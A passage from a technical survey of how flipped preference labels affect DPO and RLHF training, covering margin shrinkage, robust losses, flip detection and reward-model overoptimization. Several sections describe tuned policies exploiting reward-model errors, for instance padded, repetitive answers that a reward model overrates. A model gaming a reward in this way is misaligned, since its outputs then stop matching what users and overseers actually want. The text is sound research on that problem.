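After two passes, the three losses finished in the predicted order. With 30% of labels flipped, the cDPO policy had an accuracy of 66.9%, slightly above the clean-label policy's 66.7%, but it won only 29.9% of the contests, a loss of 20 points in win rate.

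rDPO recovered 3.5 of the 4.1 points that DPO lost at 10% flips, 4.9 of 8.3 at 20% and 5.5 of 15.5 at 30%. The declining share makes sense if rDPO can restore the scale of the reward but not the information that the flips destroyed.

The one-pass results seem to contradict the explanation, because rDPO should have helped there too but gained only 0.4 points. The optimizer may be the reason, although Luo and colleagues do not discuss it. When all margins are close to zero, the three losses differ only by a constant factor, because the push from every comparison is ½ for DPO, ½(1 − 2ε) for cDPO and ½ / (1 − 2ε) for rDPO. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels such a factor. Adam does not cancel the disagreement among the labels, which still slows the policy down.

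The losses begin to differ once margins grow. At 30% flips, raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 cuts DPO's push to 76% of its starting strength, cDPO's to 39% and rDPO's to 90%. With the β of 0.01 in these experiments, a margin of 0.5 requires the two log ratios to differ by 50 nats, so the difference between the losses plausibly mattered little before the second pass. In the movie-review experiment, rDPO was already ahead after 200 steps, which would fit if margins grew faster on that easier task.

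### Training length

A second pass over the data also moves the policy further, and it raised win rate far more than accuracy. With clean labels, DPO's win rate rose 12.2 points and its accuracy rose 2.0. With 10% flips, win rate rose 12.3 points while accuracy stayed at 65.5%. With 30% flips, win rate rose 8.1 points and accuracy fell 0.6. Most of the gain in how well these policies wrote therefore came without any gain in how well they ranked the test responses.

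Longer training could outweigh the harm from flipped labels. DPO trained for two passes with 20% flips had a win rate of 41.7%, compared with 37.8% for DPO trained for one pass on clean labels. Someone who compared only these two policies might conclude that flips had improved the model. At 30% flips, the two-pass win rate fell to 34.5%, below that of the one-pass policy trained on clean labels.

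The Gaussian model gives a rough check on whether shrinkage alone is large enough to explain the losses after one pass. Let G be the average true reward that the clean one-pass policy gains over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Its 37.8% win rate implies that the two-pass opponent has gained 0.44 more. If random flips leave the ranking alone and multiply the gain by 1 − 2ε, the one-pass policy's win rate is

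W = Φ( −(0.44 + 2εG) / √2 )

The second pair of columns uses the corresponding formula for two passes, in which the clean gain is G + 0.44.

| Flip rate | One pass, predicted | One pass, measured | Two passes, predicted | Two passes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.8 | 33.6 | 43.3 | 45.9 |
| 20% | 30.0 | 30.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| 30% | 26.3 | 26.4 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

The predictions use G = 0.76, chosen to fit the one-pass results. This value reproduces all three of those results to within 0.2 points but overstates the losses after two passes. Policies trained on noisy labels may partly catch up during the second pass, because DPO's updates shrink as margins grow and the clean-label policy slows down first.

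If G is 0.76, the clean one-pass policy should beat the reference policy about 70% of the time. As a separate check on G, we can use a study by Cho and colleagues, who made this comparison with the same starting model on UltraFeedback prompts. Their DPO policy won 78.4% of the time, which corresponds to a G of 1.11 and would predict larger one-pass losses than Luo and colleagues measured. Shrinkage therefore appears more than large enough to account for the losses, although the training data may differ between the studies.

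This fit doesn't prove that the policies moved less, because the gain in the Gaussian model depends on the correlation ρ as well as the tilt t. A policy that moved just as far but in a worse direction would have the same win rate. Stable accuracy suggests that ρ did not fall much on the recorded responses, but it could have fallen on the tuned policy's own responses. Measuring each policy's KL divergence from the reference would help distinguish a smaller move from a worse direction. A more direct test would be to lower β or extend training until the policy trained with flipped labels had moved as far as the clean-label one, then compare their win rates.

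The second pass also shows possible signs of memorization. Between the first and second passes, DPO's accuracy rose by 2.0 points with clean labels but fell by 0.9 points with 20% flips and 0.6 with 30%. A policy trained twice on the same wrong label can start to fit that label and whatever features distinguish it. rDPO's accuracy fell by 1.7 points at 30% flips, while cDPO's rose by 1.2.

The push formulas may explain this. cDPO's push reverses once the margin exceeds log( (1 − ε) / ε ), so no single label can pull the margin far beyond that limit. rDPO's push never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), however well the policy fits the label. If so, fitting wrong labels more closely is part of the tradeoff for rDPO's higher win rate. But the changes in accuracy are small and come from only three seeds per condition.

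### Gains that do not depend on finding the flips

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO try to correct individual comparisons. Both had average win rates of about 54% after two passes with flipped labels, better than DPO trained on clean labels. The evidence only partly supports the explanation that they find the flips and undo them.

PLC-DPO begins with ordinary DPO and then compares each margin with the running average. A margin well above the average counts as evidence that the label is right, one well below it as evidence that the label is reversed, and one near it as evidence of a tie. Cho and colleagues turn this evidence into three weights that sum to one and use them to mix the DPO loss, the loss for the reversed label, and a loss that discourages large margins in either direction. The mixture counts for more when one weight is clearly larger than the others.

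RW-DPO gives each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of its label to

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)

A reliability of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the comparison uninformative, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the reliability, w, at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. With Luo and colleagues' settings for the language model, even the most strongly contradicted comparisons kept a reliability of about 0.54, so the method nearly ignored them but never reversed them.

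RW-DPO was also only moderately good at finding flips. It rated about 30% of the flipped comparisons as less reliable, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At a 10% flip rate, only 24% of the comparisons it rated as less reliable were flipped. A single label gives limited evidence of whether it was flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand and the true margin is known, the best possible guess is wrong 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 5% of the time at a margin of 3.

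When 10%, 20% or 30% of comparisons were flipped, exactly that share of PLC-DPO's correction fell on the flipped ones, which is no better than chance. Luo and colleagues calculated these shares from the final policy, so PLC-DPO may have targeted flips better earlier in training. It still matched RW-DPO's win rate, so most of its gain probably did not come from accurately repairing individual flips.

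The results without injected flips are consistent with this. After one pass, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO had win rates of 48.5% and 48.8%, about 11 points above DPO. After two passes, they were still 3.8 and 2.8 points ahead. Correcting UltraFeedback's natural label errors could explain some of this lead, but both methods had lower accuracy than DPO. In Cho and colleagues' own one-pass tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO beat DPO on five of seven prompt sets but won only 42.5% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 45.8% on HH-RLHF. Its advantage therefore depends on the prompts as well as the labels.

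Another possibility is that these methods move the policy further from the reference policy. Luo and colleagues note that giving contradicted comparisons less weight makes the margins larger at the next fit. When the labels that contradict it count for less, a policy can move further in the direction it has already taken, whether or not those labels are wrong. That would raise win rate without raising accuracy, even on clean data. But this is an inference from the pattern of results, and confirming it would require measuring the distance from the reference policy.

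### Reward variance in reinforcement learning

In RLHF, the size of the reward affects how fast the policy learns as well as where it ends up. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a theory of a related quantity, reward variance, which is how much rewards differ among the policy's own responses to the same prompt. Low reward variance makes the training objective nearly flat around the current policy, so the policy learns slowly even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

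The reason lies in the gradient of the average reward. For a single prompt, leaving out the KL penalty, it is

E[ (r(y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y) ]

where r̄ is the policy's average reward on that prompt and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly make response y more likely. If every response scores close to r̄, the first factor is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Dividing all rewards by 100 leaves accuracy untouched and makes this gradient 100 times smaller.

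After the same amount of training, a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore produce a worse policy than a less accurate one whose scores vary more. The result also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give widely different scores to one language model's responses and nearly identical scores to another's, a difference that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons cannot measure.

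Random flips should lower reward variance because they shrink the margins between responses. With 20% flips, close preferences keep about 60% of their margin and therefore about 36% of their variance, and clear preferences keep less. This link between flips and variance is inferred from the margin formula, but the reinforcement-learning results of Chowdhury and colleagues are consistent with it. With 40% flips in the movie-review task, the policy's average reward was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model and 0.94 with one trained with the rDPO correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variance, however, because 40% flips also make a reward model less accurate.

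Many reinforcement-learning systems rescale rewards to a standard size. Rescaling would undo a uniform shrinkage, so a policy trained on rescaled rewards should lose less from flips than the formula suggests. But it would not undo the uneven compression in the first table, where the margin of a 99% preference is eleven times that of a 60% preference without flips and less than eight times with 5% flips.

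## Does optimization compound a small error in the reward?

Shrunken margins leave a policy too close to its starting point, but optimization could also take it too far. If training pushes the policy toward responses that the learned reward scores too highly, a few errors in the reward can become common errors in the policy's output. Pan and colleagues argue that reward models memorize patterns in wrong labels and that policy optimization then amplifies these errors. They support this with their estimates of label noise in public datasets, which don't measure how optimization affects the errors.

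Policies tuned against reward models trained with 25% of the labels flipped get worse under heavy optimization, apparently sooner than with clean labels. The evidence is much weaker at 10%, where more training did not increase the damage in the only experiment where this can be checked.

### How overrated responses become common

Write the learned reward as the true reward r plus an error e, so that a response with a positive e is overrated. Training tilts the reference policy by exp(t × learned reward), as in the Gaussian model. As t grows, the policy's average true reward and average error change at the rates

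d E[r] / dt = Var(r) + Cov(r, e)

d E[e] / dt = Var(e) + Cov(r, e)

The variances and the covariance are taken over the policy's responses to a prompt at the current t. If errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero and the average error rises at the rate Var(e), so the learned reward increasingly overstates the policy's quality.

True quality still improves in that case, because Var(r) is positive. It declines only if the overrated responses are bad so often that Cov(r, e) falls below −Var(r). This never happens in the Gaussian model, because its covariances stay the same as the policy moves away from the reference policy. For quality to decline, the reward must become less reliable as the policy moves.

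Optimization is likely to compound a small error in the reward. Unusual responses are rare in the training comparisons, so a reward model's scores for them are mostly extrapolation. They are also rare in the accuracy test, so mistakes about them lower the measured accuracy only slightly. Optimization then makes the highest-scoring of these responses common.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 2% of the reference policy's responses are padded and repetitive, with a true reward of −1. The true rewards of its other responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One reward model is trained on clean labels and another on partly flipped labels. Both score the other responses correctly, but the first wrongly gives half of the padded responses a score of 4, and the second gives all of them that score. On pairs of the reference policy's responses,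 the flips lower accuracy from 98.4% to 96.7%.

| t | Distance with clean labels | Overrated responses, clean | Overrated responses, flips | Win rate against the reference policy, clean | Win rate, flips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 nats | 2.6% | 5.1% | 56.3 | 55.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 nats | 6.2% | 11.7% | 61.2 | 58.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 nats | 13.4% | 23.6% | 63.3 | 57.9 | 5.4 |
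| 1 | 1.0 nats | 25.2% | 40.3% | 61.2 | 52.3 | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 nats | 57.2% | 72.8% | 46.2 | 35.4 | 10.8 |

The accuracy loss is under two points in every row, but the win-rate loss grows from 0.7 points to 10.8. Win rate peaks earlier with flipped labels, at a t of about 0.6 instead of 0.75. By the last row, both policies are worse than the reference policy, even though their average learned reward rises throughout. The numbers depend heavily on the score of 4, which was chosen to make the effect easy to see.

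### What compounding predicts

Measured curves have a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives formulas for how the score from a gold reward model changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. The formula for reinforcement learning, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also uses, is

R(d) = d(u − v log d)

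where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and u and v are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Quality peaks at d = exp(u/v − 1), where it equals v times d. The peak is sensitive to the ratio of the constants. If u/v falls from 3.0 to 2.8 and v stays the same, the peak moves from 55 nats to 37 and quality at the peak drops by 18%.

If label flips compound in this way, they should make true quality peak earlier and lower, and the loss relative to clean labels should grow with optimization pressure. A growing loss would not by itself show compounding, because the loss against a clean-label opponent also grows with distance in the Gaussian model. A policy that gets worse in absolute terms while its learned reward keeps rising is better evidence.

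Repeated rounds of training should worsen the effect of a reward error if developers keep the same reward model, because tilting a policy by exp(t × learned reward) twice is the same as tilting it once with 2t. Collecting new labels on the tuned policy's own responses could prevent this, since a new reward model can learn that the overrated responses are bad, but it would not help if the labelers repeat their mistakes. Repeated mistakes may explain why accuracy on math problems slipped over four rounds of DPO in Ye and colleagues' experiments, even though a small model judged fresh responses in each round.

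Best-of-n sampling helps separate compounding from the effect of shrunken margins. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one that the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing every margin by ten would not change which response is selected. If flipped labels lower quality under best-of-n, they must have worsened the reward model's ranking of some responses.

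Margins can shrink a lot while accuracy holds up. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on reward models trained on HH-RLHF with 0% to 50% of labels swapped at random. DeBERTa (86 million parameters) lost half its average margin when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) did so at 32.6%. The formula for close preferences predicts this halving at 25%, between the two.

The same experiments suggest how flipped labels could lead a reward model to overrate some responses. The correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% swaps, which points to more reliance on superficial features. A policy tuned against such a reward could raise its score by writing longer responses. But at 50% swaps, the labels contain no information about which response is better, so the reward model has no better signal to learn from. The increase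 is probably much smaller at 5% or 10%.

### Overoptimization with clean labels

Overoptimization is a decline in true quality under continued optimization, and it doesn't require flipped labels. The 2022 scaling-law experiments used a gold reward model to label comparisons without noise, then trained smaller reward models on them. Policies tuned against the smaller models still overoptimized, so limited data and limited model size were enough to cause the decline.

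Reinforcement learning improved the policy more slowly than best-of-n per nat of KL divergence, and also overoptimized it more slowly. Larger policies started better and gained less from optimization, but overoptimized about as much as smaller ones. A KL penalty affected where a policy stopped. At a given KL divergence, it raised the learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold score.

DPO policies overoptimize too, although they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fits the formula above to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models and those with a tighter KL limit relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rate. Flipped labels would therefore add to a problem DPO already has.

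### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct early test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, then reversed 25% of the labels. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on the clean and noisy versions. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against these reward models, using best-of-n sampling and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm). Best-of-n used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence.

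With clean labels, Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing any overoptimization within that range, and they used the noisy labels to make it visible. This fits the prediction that flips bring the peak forward. So does a comparison of ways to combine five reward models, in which optimizing the average of the five scores led to overoptimization under best-of-n with 25% flips but not with clean labels. Shrinkage can't be the cause, because best-of-n ignores the size of margins.

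The five reward models learned from the same labels and differed only in random seed, so when they disagreed about a response, at least some of their scores were unreliable. Disagreement started much higher with 25% of the labels flipped than with clean labels. During PPO against the models' average score, it grew by a factor of about 2.5 with flips and almost 3 without. In both cases, optimization moved the policy toward responses that the models scored less reliably. Flips raised the starting level of disagreement more clearly than its rate of growth.

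The paper's headline result is harder to interpret. Combining reward models cautiously improved the final gold score under best-of-n by up to 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones, compared with using a single model. However, the win rates hardly differ. With 44-million-parameter reward models, penalizing disagreement gave a win rate against single models of 57.2% with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones, with standard deviations of about one point. If the single models gained less with noisy labels, the same improvement would be larger as a percentage.

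PPO produced visibly bad text in an example that Coste and colleagues print. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy tuned against a single reward model named the airport and then repeated several times that it is a major hub. They describe such long, repetitive answers as a sign that the reward model had learned to favor length.

They cut off most of their PPO charts at a KL value of 150, but this isn't comparable with 150 nats in other work because they estimated KL as the average of half the squared log ratio between the two policies. If they applied this estimator to whole responses, a value of 150 means a true KL divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats.

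*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of preference labels for a 7-billion-parameter model: paid human annotators, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of labels flipped at random, and a single GPT-4 prompt. As optimization continued, win rate rose and then fell with the human labels and the noisy simulated labels, but it did not fall with the more consistent GPT-4 labels. With human labels, win rate was 51% for best-of-16 and 50.7% for best-of-1,024, so optimizing further, from 1.8 to 5.9 nats, did not improve it.

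The researchers suggest that inconsistent annotation partly explains the overoptimization. One annotation differed from the majority of three others at a rate of 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulated pool and 0.10 for GPT-4. Overoptimization was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the random flips, though it also seemed to occur with flips alone.

The effect on final quality is less clear. When people compared the PPO policies with an OpenAI model, Davinci003, the policy trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time and the one trained on GPT-4 labels won 50%. The starting model won 44%, so training on the noisy labels seems to have produced no improvement by human judgment. It did produce an improvement by the standard used in training: the simulated annotators, without their random label flips, preferred the noisy-label policy to Davinci003 46.8% of the time, against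 36.7% for the starting model. Differences between human and simulated preferences could therefore explain much of the seven-point gap between the two PPO policies.

Wen and colleagues isolated the effect of flipped labels better. Their ten reward models differed only in the share of labels flipped, and best-of-n used up to 1,280 responses, a KL divergence of 6.2 nats. When the clean-label model served as the true standard, optimizing against the others barely reduced true quality at any KL distance. When a model trained with 15% flips was the standard, quality declined for nearly all the others. Flipped training labels were therefore not enough to cause overoptimization over this range, and whether it occurred depended on which model defined quality.

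Few experiments measure the flip rate, the accuracy lost, the quality lost and the distance reached together. Wen and colleagues come closest with best-of-n, but they present the results for individual flip rates in charts. Coste and colleagues give only a range of accuracy, 60% to 75%, across all their reward models. Luo and colleagues report the first three measures in their comparison of DPO policies, but not the distance. It is therefore impossible to say how many points of win rate a policy at, say, 5 nats loses for each point of reward accuracy lost.

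### How far noise should move the peak

A recent theory suggests that modest noise should have a small effect on the distance a policy can safely travel. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat tuning as choosing among responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards, using only what a set of comparisons reveals about them. They prove that the gain in average true reward is at most

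σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL limit in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Moving further helps only while K is below the logarithm. Beyond that point the data cannot support a larger gain, and the policy risks overoptimization. The safe distance therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

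The same upper limit holds for clean labels and for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable method can reach a constant fraction of that limit in either case, but with noisy labels the constant depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of true rewards.

This limit and the earlier formula for effective sample size together give a rough estimate of the effect of random flips. If flips at rate ε make M comparisons worth M(1 − 2ε)² clean ones, the safe distance falls by 2 log(1 / (1 − 2ε)), which is 0.4 nats at 10% flips, 1.0 at 20% and 1.8 at 30%. Luo and colleagues' study had 19,852 comparisons. If the safe distance is log(pM) with p = 1, it would fall from 9.9 nats to 9.5 at 10% flips and to 8.1 at 30%, and the best achievable gain would fall by 2% and 10%. If only 1% of responses suit any given prompt (p = 0.01), the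 gain would fall by about 4% and 19%.

Aouad and colleagues don't make this calculation, which applies a formula for estimating preferences to a different problem. Still, it indicates where compounding could matter. A policy that stops well short of its safe distance would lose little from a shift of half a nat, while a policy already past its peak would end up further past it.

Their experiments support the logarithmic growth under heavy noise. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and smaller models learned from the labels. In the noisy version, the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The researchers measured the highest true quality each reward model could reach with best-of-n, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt, or 8.0 nats.

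For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, a curve proportional to √log M, plus a constant, explained 95.1% of the variation in peak quality with noisy labels and 99.2% with clean ones. A linear curve in M explained only 53.7% with noisy labels. A curve in log M fit the noisy results as well as √log M did, so the exact shape is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. Their fits show that more data keeps helping under noise, but not how much the noise lowers quality at a fixed amount of data.

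### Accuracy as a predictor of policy quality

If optimization favors the outputs that a reward model most overestimates, average accuracy should predict policy quality less well as optimization pressure increases. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that it does. They found a weaker rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality for PPO than for best-of-n. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, and it changed the policy more aggressively than best-of-n did.

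They also repeated the PPO experiment with four KL penalties. The correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.50 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. This pattern is expected because a moderate penalty keeps the policy closer to the responses on which accuracy is informative. But the main experiment, which used the same reward models and no penalty, gave 0.61. The two runs without a penalty therefore differ by 0.13, which is most of the 0.19 maximum gain from adding one, so more runs are needed to confirm the trend.

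Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error, which measures how far the confidence implied by reward margins differs from actual accuracy, correlated only weakly, at 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The weak correlation is unsurprising for best-of-n, because the size of the margins doesn't affect which response wins.

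Other evidence is divided. In *RewardBench 2*, Smith, Hajishirzi and Lambert (2025) report that accuracy on their benchmark correlates highly with performance in best-of-n and PPO. But *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reviews studies in which reward-model scores did not track the performance of tuned policies. It also cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which focus on a reward model's failures, predict policy performance better than averages do.

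These findings are compatible if a harder test exposes more of the errors that optimization would exploit. A random sample of ordinary pairs can miss them, as in the example with padded responses. A reward model's validation loss may not reveal them either. Coste and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter reward models on clean labels, varying only the random seed. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

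Not every ranking error does harm. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward that preserves the true ranking of responses is enough to improve a policy. It also shows that a family of losses called symmetric losses yields such a reward despite noisy labels. The result doesn't establish that the policy improves as much as it would with clean labels. With limited data, a reward model will misrank some responses, so the guarantee no longer fully applies.

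### Stronger restraint and longer training

Gao and colleagues found that holding DPO policies closer to the reference policy generally did not recover the win rate lost to flipped labels. It should have recovered some if the flips made policies overshoot. For summarization with random or stochastic noise, a stronger KL penalty sometimes lowered win rate further, and more dropout significantly hurt performance.

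This counts against compounding in their experiment, but the policies may never have moved far enough for it to occur, and stopping sooner can only hurt a policy that has not reached its peak. At 10% flips, a DPO policy that fits the label frequencies exactly has a margin of at most 2.2. With their standard β of 0.5, its two log ratios therefore differ by at most 4.4 nats. With the β of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues used, the limit would be 220 nats.

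In Coste and colleagues' experiments, policy quality peaked and then declined, and a KL penalty only partly helped. With a single reward model trained with 25% of labels flipped, PPO needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which reduced quality significantly. A penalty of 0.01 gave the best final quality, as it did with clean labels. Cautious combinations of five reward models needed a penalty of only 0.01 to prevent a decline, with no notable loss of quality. Stopping training earlier avoids the worst of the decline but does not correct the errors in the reward.

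Luo and colleagues' results provide a separate check on whether the loss grows with training. The Gaussian formula W = Φ(difference / √2) converts each win rate W into a difference in average quality, in standard deviations, so that losses at different win rates can be compared. This table shows the quality lost to flipped labels after one and two passes over the data.

| Flip rate | Quality lost, one pass | Quality lost, two passes |
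|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.56 |

At 10% and 20% flips, the second pass moved the policies further and raised their win rates without increasing the loss. At 30%, the loss grew by a quarter, but the second pass still improved the policy, so none of these policies had clearly passed its peak. Compounding could still be present but offset, because shrunken margins leave the policies room to catch up. However, the losses at 10% and 20% can be explained without compounding, and longer training would be a better test for it.

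### Fixed errors and redrawn errors

Whether errors compound also depends on when they arise. Random label flips partly average out while the reward model learns from many comparisons, but the remaining error stays fixed throughout policy training. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of padding, for example, every update that includes such padding pushes the policy in the same direction.

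Errors that change at every query have a different effect. In reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a program often checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) generate several answers to each problem and compute each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

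*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyzes what happens when all the rewards in a group are reversed with probability p, and a new random draw decides this each time. If A is the list of correct advantages and every answer in the group receives its reward from the tests, the average over draws is

E[A′] = (1 − 2p)A

The expected update keeps its direction as long as p is below one half. At p = 10%, it is 80% as large as it would be without errors. Individual updates vary around it with a standard deviation of 2√(p(1 − p)) times A, which is 0.6 times A at this error rate. Averaging over k independent draws divides the standard deviation by √k, so after nine draws it is 0.2 times A, while the expected update is still 0.8 times A. If the error were fixed instead of redrawn each time, the ninth update on a problem would go in the same wrong direction as the first.

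Random flips weaken preference labels by the same factor, 1 − 2p, but here further training draws new random errors, whereas further training against a fixed reward model does not. The paper cautions that its result applies to this way of corrupting rewards, not to faulty checkers in general. For example, a program that always accepts a certain wrong answer repeats the same error. The formula also changes when some answers in a group receive penalties instead of test scores.

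However, fixed errors are not always equally harmful. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answers to a chosen share of 2,048 training problems with wrong ones. Each replacement was the model's most common wrong answer among 96 samples for that problem. The error stayed the same throughout training and rewarded a mistake the model was already inclined to make.

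Llama models reached high rewards on this data but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers. Qwen models still generalized when almost all the targets were wrong, possibly because training strengthened abilities they already had, whatever the targets were. The comparison with preference tuning is also loose, because a wrong target applies to one problem, while an error in a reward model can affect similar responses to every prompt.

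## Does noise erase the finest distinctions first?

Some comparisons are easy, such as a correct answer against a wrong one, while others are close, with one good response slightly better than another. A model needs far more labels to learn a close preference than an easy one, so flipped labels could erase fine distinctions and leave coarse ones intact. Easy pairs would then keep held-out accuracy high. But a policy that already writes well has mostly fine distinctions left to learn, and without them it could lose many head-to-head comparisons.

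The arithmetic supports this explanation if the judge is consistent on close calls, but most of the experiments don't. In several of them, policies did no worse, and sometimes better, when training gave close pairs less weight or left them out.

### How many labels a close preference needs

Suppose a share ½ + δ of people prefer response A to response B. Random flips at rate ε move the expected share of labels for A to ½ + (1 − 2ε)δ. For a majority of n independent labels to favor A about 98% of the time, that share must lie two standard errors above one half, which requires

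n = 1 / ( (1 − 2ε)²δ² ) − 4

| Share who prefer A | Labels needed, no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2,496 | 3,902 | 6,940 | 15,621 |
| 55% | 396 | 621 | 1,107 | 2,496 |
| 60% | 96 | 152 | 274 | 621 |
| 75% | 12 | 21 | 40 | 96 |

Flipping 20% of the labels multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.8 for close preferences and 3.3 for a 75% preference. The proportional increase is slightly larger for clear preferences, but they need so few labels that most datasets still have more than enough. By contrast, a 52% preference needs more than 4,000 extra labels.

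Few datasets have hundreds of labels on a single pair. A model learns a distinction, such as whether explanations are better with a worked example, by pooling many comparisons, so n is the number of comparisons that bear on that distinction. With 400 of them, the weakest preference a model can detect is about 55.0% without flips, 56.2% with 10% flips, 58.3% with 20% and 62.4% with 30%. Modest flip rates therefore make only a narrow range of preferences undetectable.

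### Why the loss barely lowers accuracy

Ordering close pairs correctly adds little to measured accuracy because the test labels on those pairs are nearly random. If 55% of people prefer A to B, a model that ranks A first agrees with 55% of the labels on such pairs, only ten points more than a model that ranks B first.

An invented example shows how much reward accuracy and win rate can diverge. The test set contains equal numbers of pairs in which 55%, 60%, 75% and 90% of people prefer the better response, and the reward model has learned each distinction from 100 comparisons. The policy already avoids bad responses, so on each prompt it chooses between two good ones, and 55% of people prefer the better one. Its opponent is the policy trained on clean labels, and the judge always picks the better response, counting a tie as half a win.

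| Flip rate | Preference accuracy | Policy chooses the better response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.5 | 84.3 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 69.2 | 78.9 | 47.3 |
| 20% | 68.7 | 72.6 | 44.2 |
| 30% | 67.8 | 65.6 | 40.6 |

Win rate falls by 2.7, 5.8 and 9.4 points, while accuracy falls by 0.3, 0.8 and 1.7.

This result depends on how reliable the judge is. If the judge were as inconsistent as the labels and picked the better response only 55% of the time, the win-rate losses would shrink to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 points, and there would be no amplification. The explanation therefore requires a judge that is more reliable on fine distinctions than the test labels are. A reward model used as the judge is consistent, because it always gives the same verdict on the same two responses, but its verdicts on close pairs could be consistently wrong.

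The example also can't produce the small rise in accuracy that Luo and colleagues measured after one pass over flipped data, because losing fine distinctions can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.

### Flips on close pairs are the hardest to find

A developer might hope to protect fine distinctions by finding the flipped labels and reversing them. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can do this with one label per comparison. They assume that the true margin d is known and that the label is as likely to be flipped as not. Even the best possible test is then wrong with probability

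1 / ( 1 + exp|d| )

The best guess about which response a person prefers is wrong as often as people honestly choose the less popular one. If 55% of people prefer A, guessing A is wrong 45% of the time. When the label says B, it may have been flipped, or the annotator may belong to the 45% who prefer B.

At realistic flip rates, close pairs offer even less to work with. When a label contradicts the true preference, the odds that it is flipped are

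( ε / (1 − ε) ) · exp|d|

If 10% of labels are flipped, a given label is more likely flipped than not only when more than 90% of people prefer the response it marks as worse. When preferences are more evenly split, the best guess is always that the label wasn't flipped, so the test never detects a flip.

Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. Luo and colleagues show that this requires margins slightly larger than log n, where n is now the number of comparisons in the dataset. For the 19,852 comparisons in their language-model experiment, log n is 9.9. At that margin, only about one person in 20,000 would disagree with the preference. If a fixed share of the comparisons has margins below some constant, the chance of identifying all the flips approaches zero as the dataset grows.

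Their simulations agree with the theory. They flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only comparisons whose true margin exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, their method, RW-DPO, flagged 70% of the flips, and 83% of its flags were correct. With a threshold of 4.5, these figures were 98% and 94%.

A test with real responses suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues reversed the labels of "hard pairs", a term they do not define, and measured the probability that PLC-DPO's flip score was higher for a reversed pair than for an unreversed one, where 0.5 is chance. When they reversed 20% of the labels, the probability was 0.49 for hard pairs, compared with 0.73 in a separate test that reversed labels without targeting hard pairs.

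At 5% hard-pair flips, the score fell to 0.29, far worse than guessing. The closeness of the pairs alone would bring the score down to chance but not below it. The policy may already have ranked many hard pairs opposite to their original labels, so reversing those labels made them look more trustworthy.

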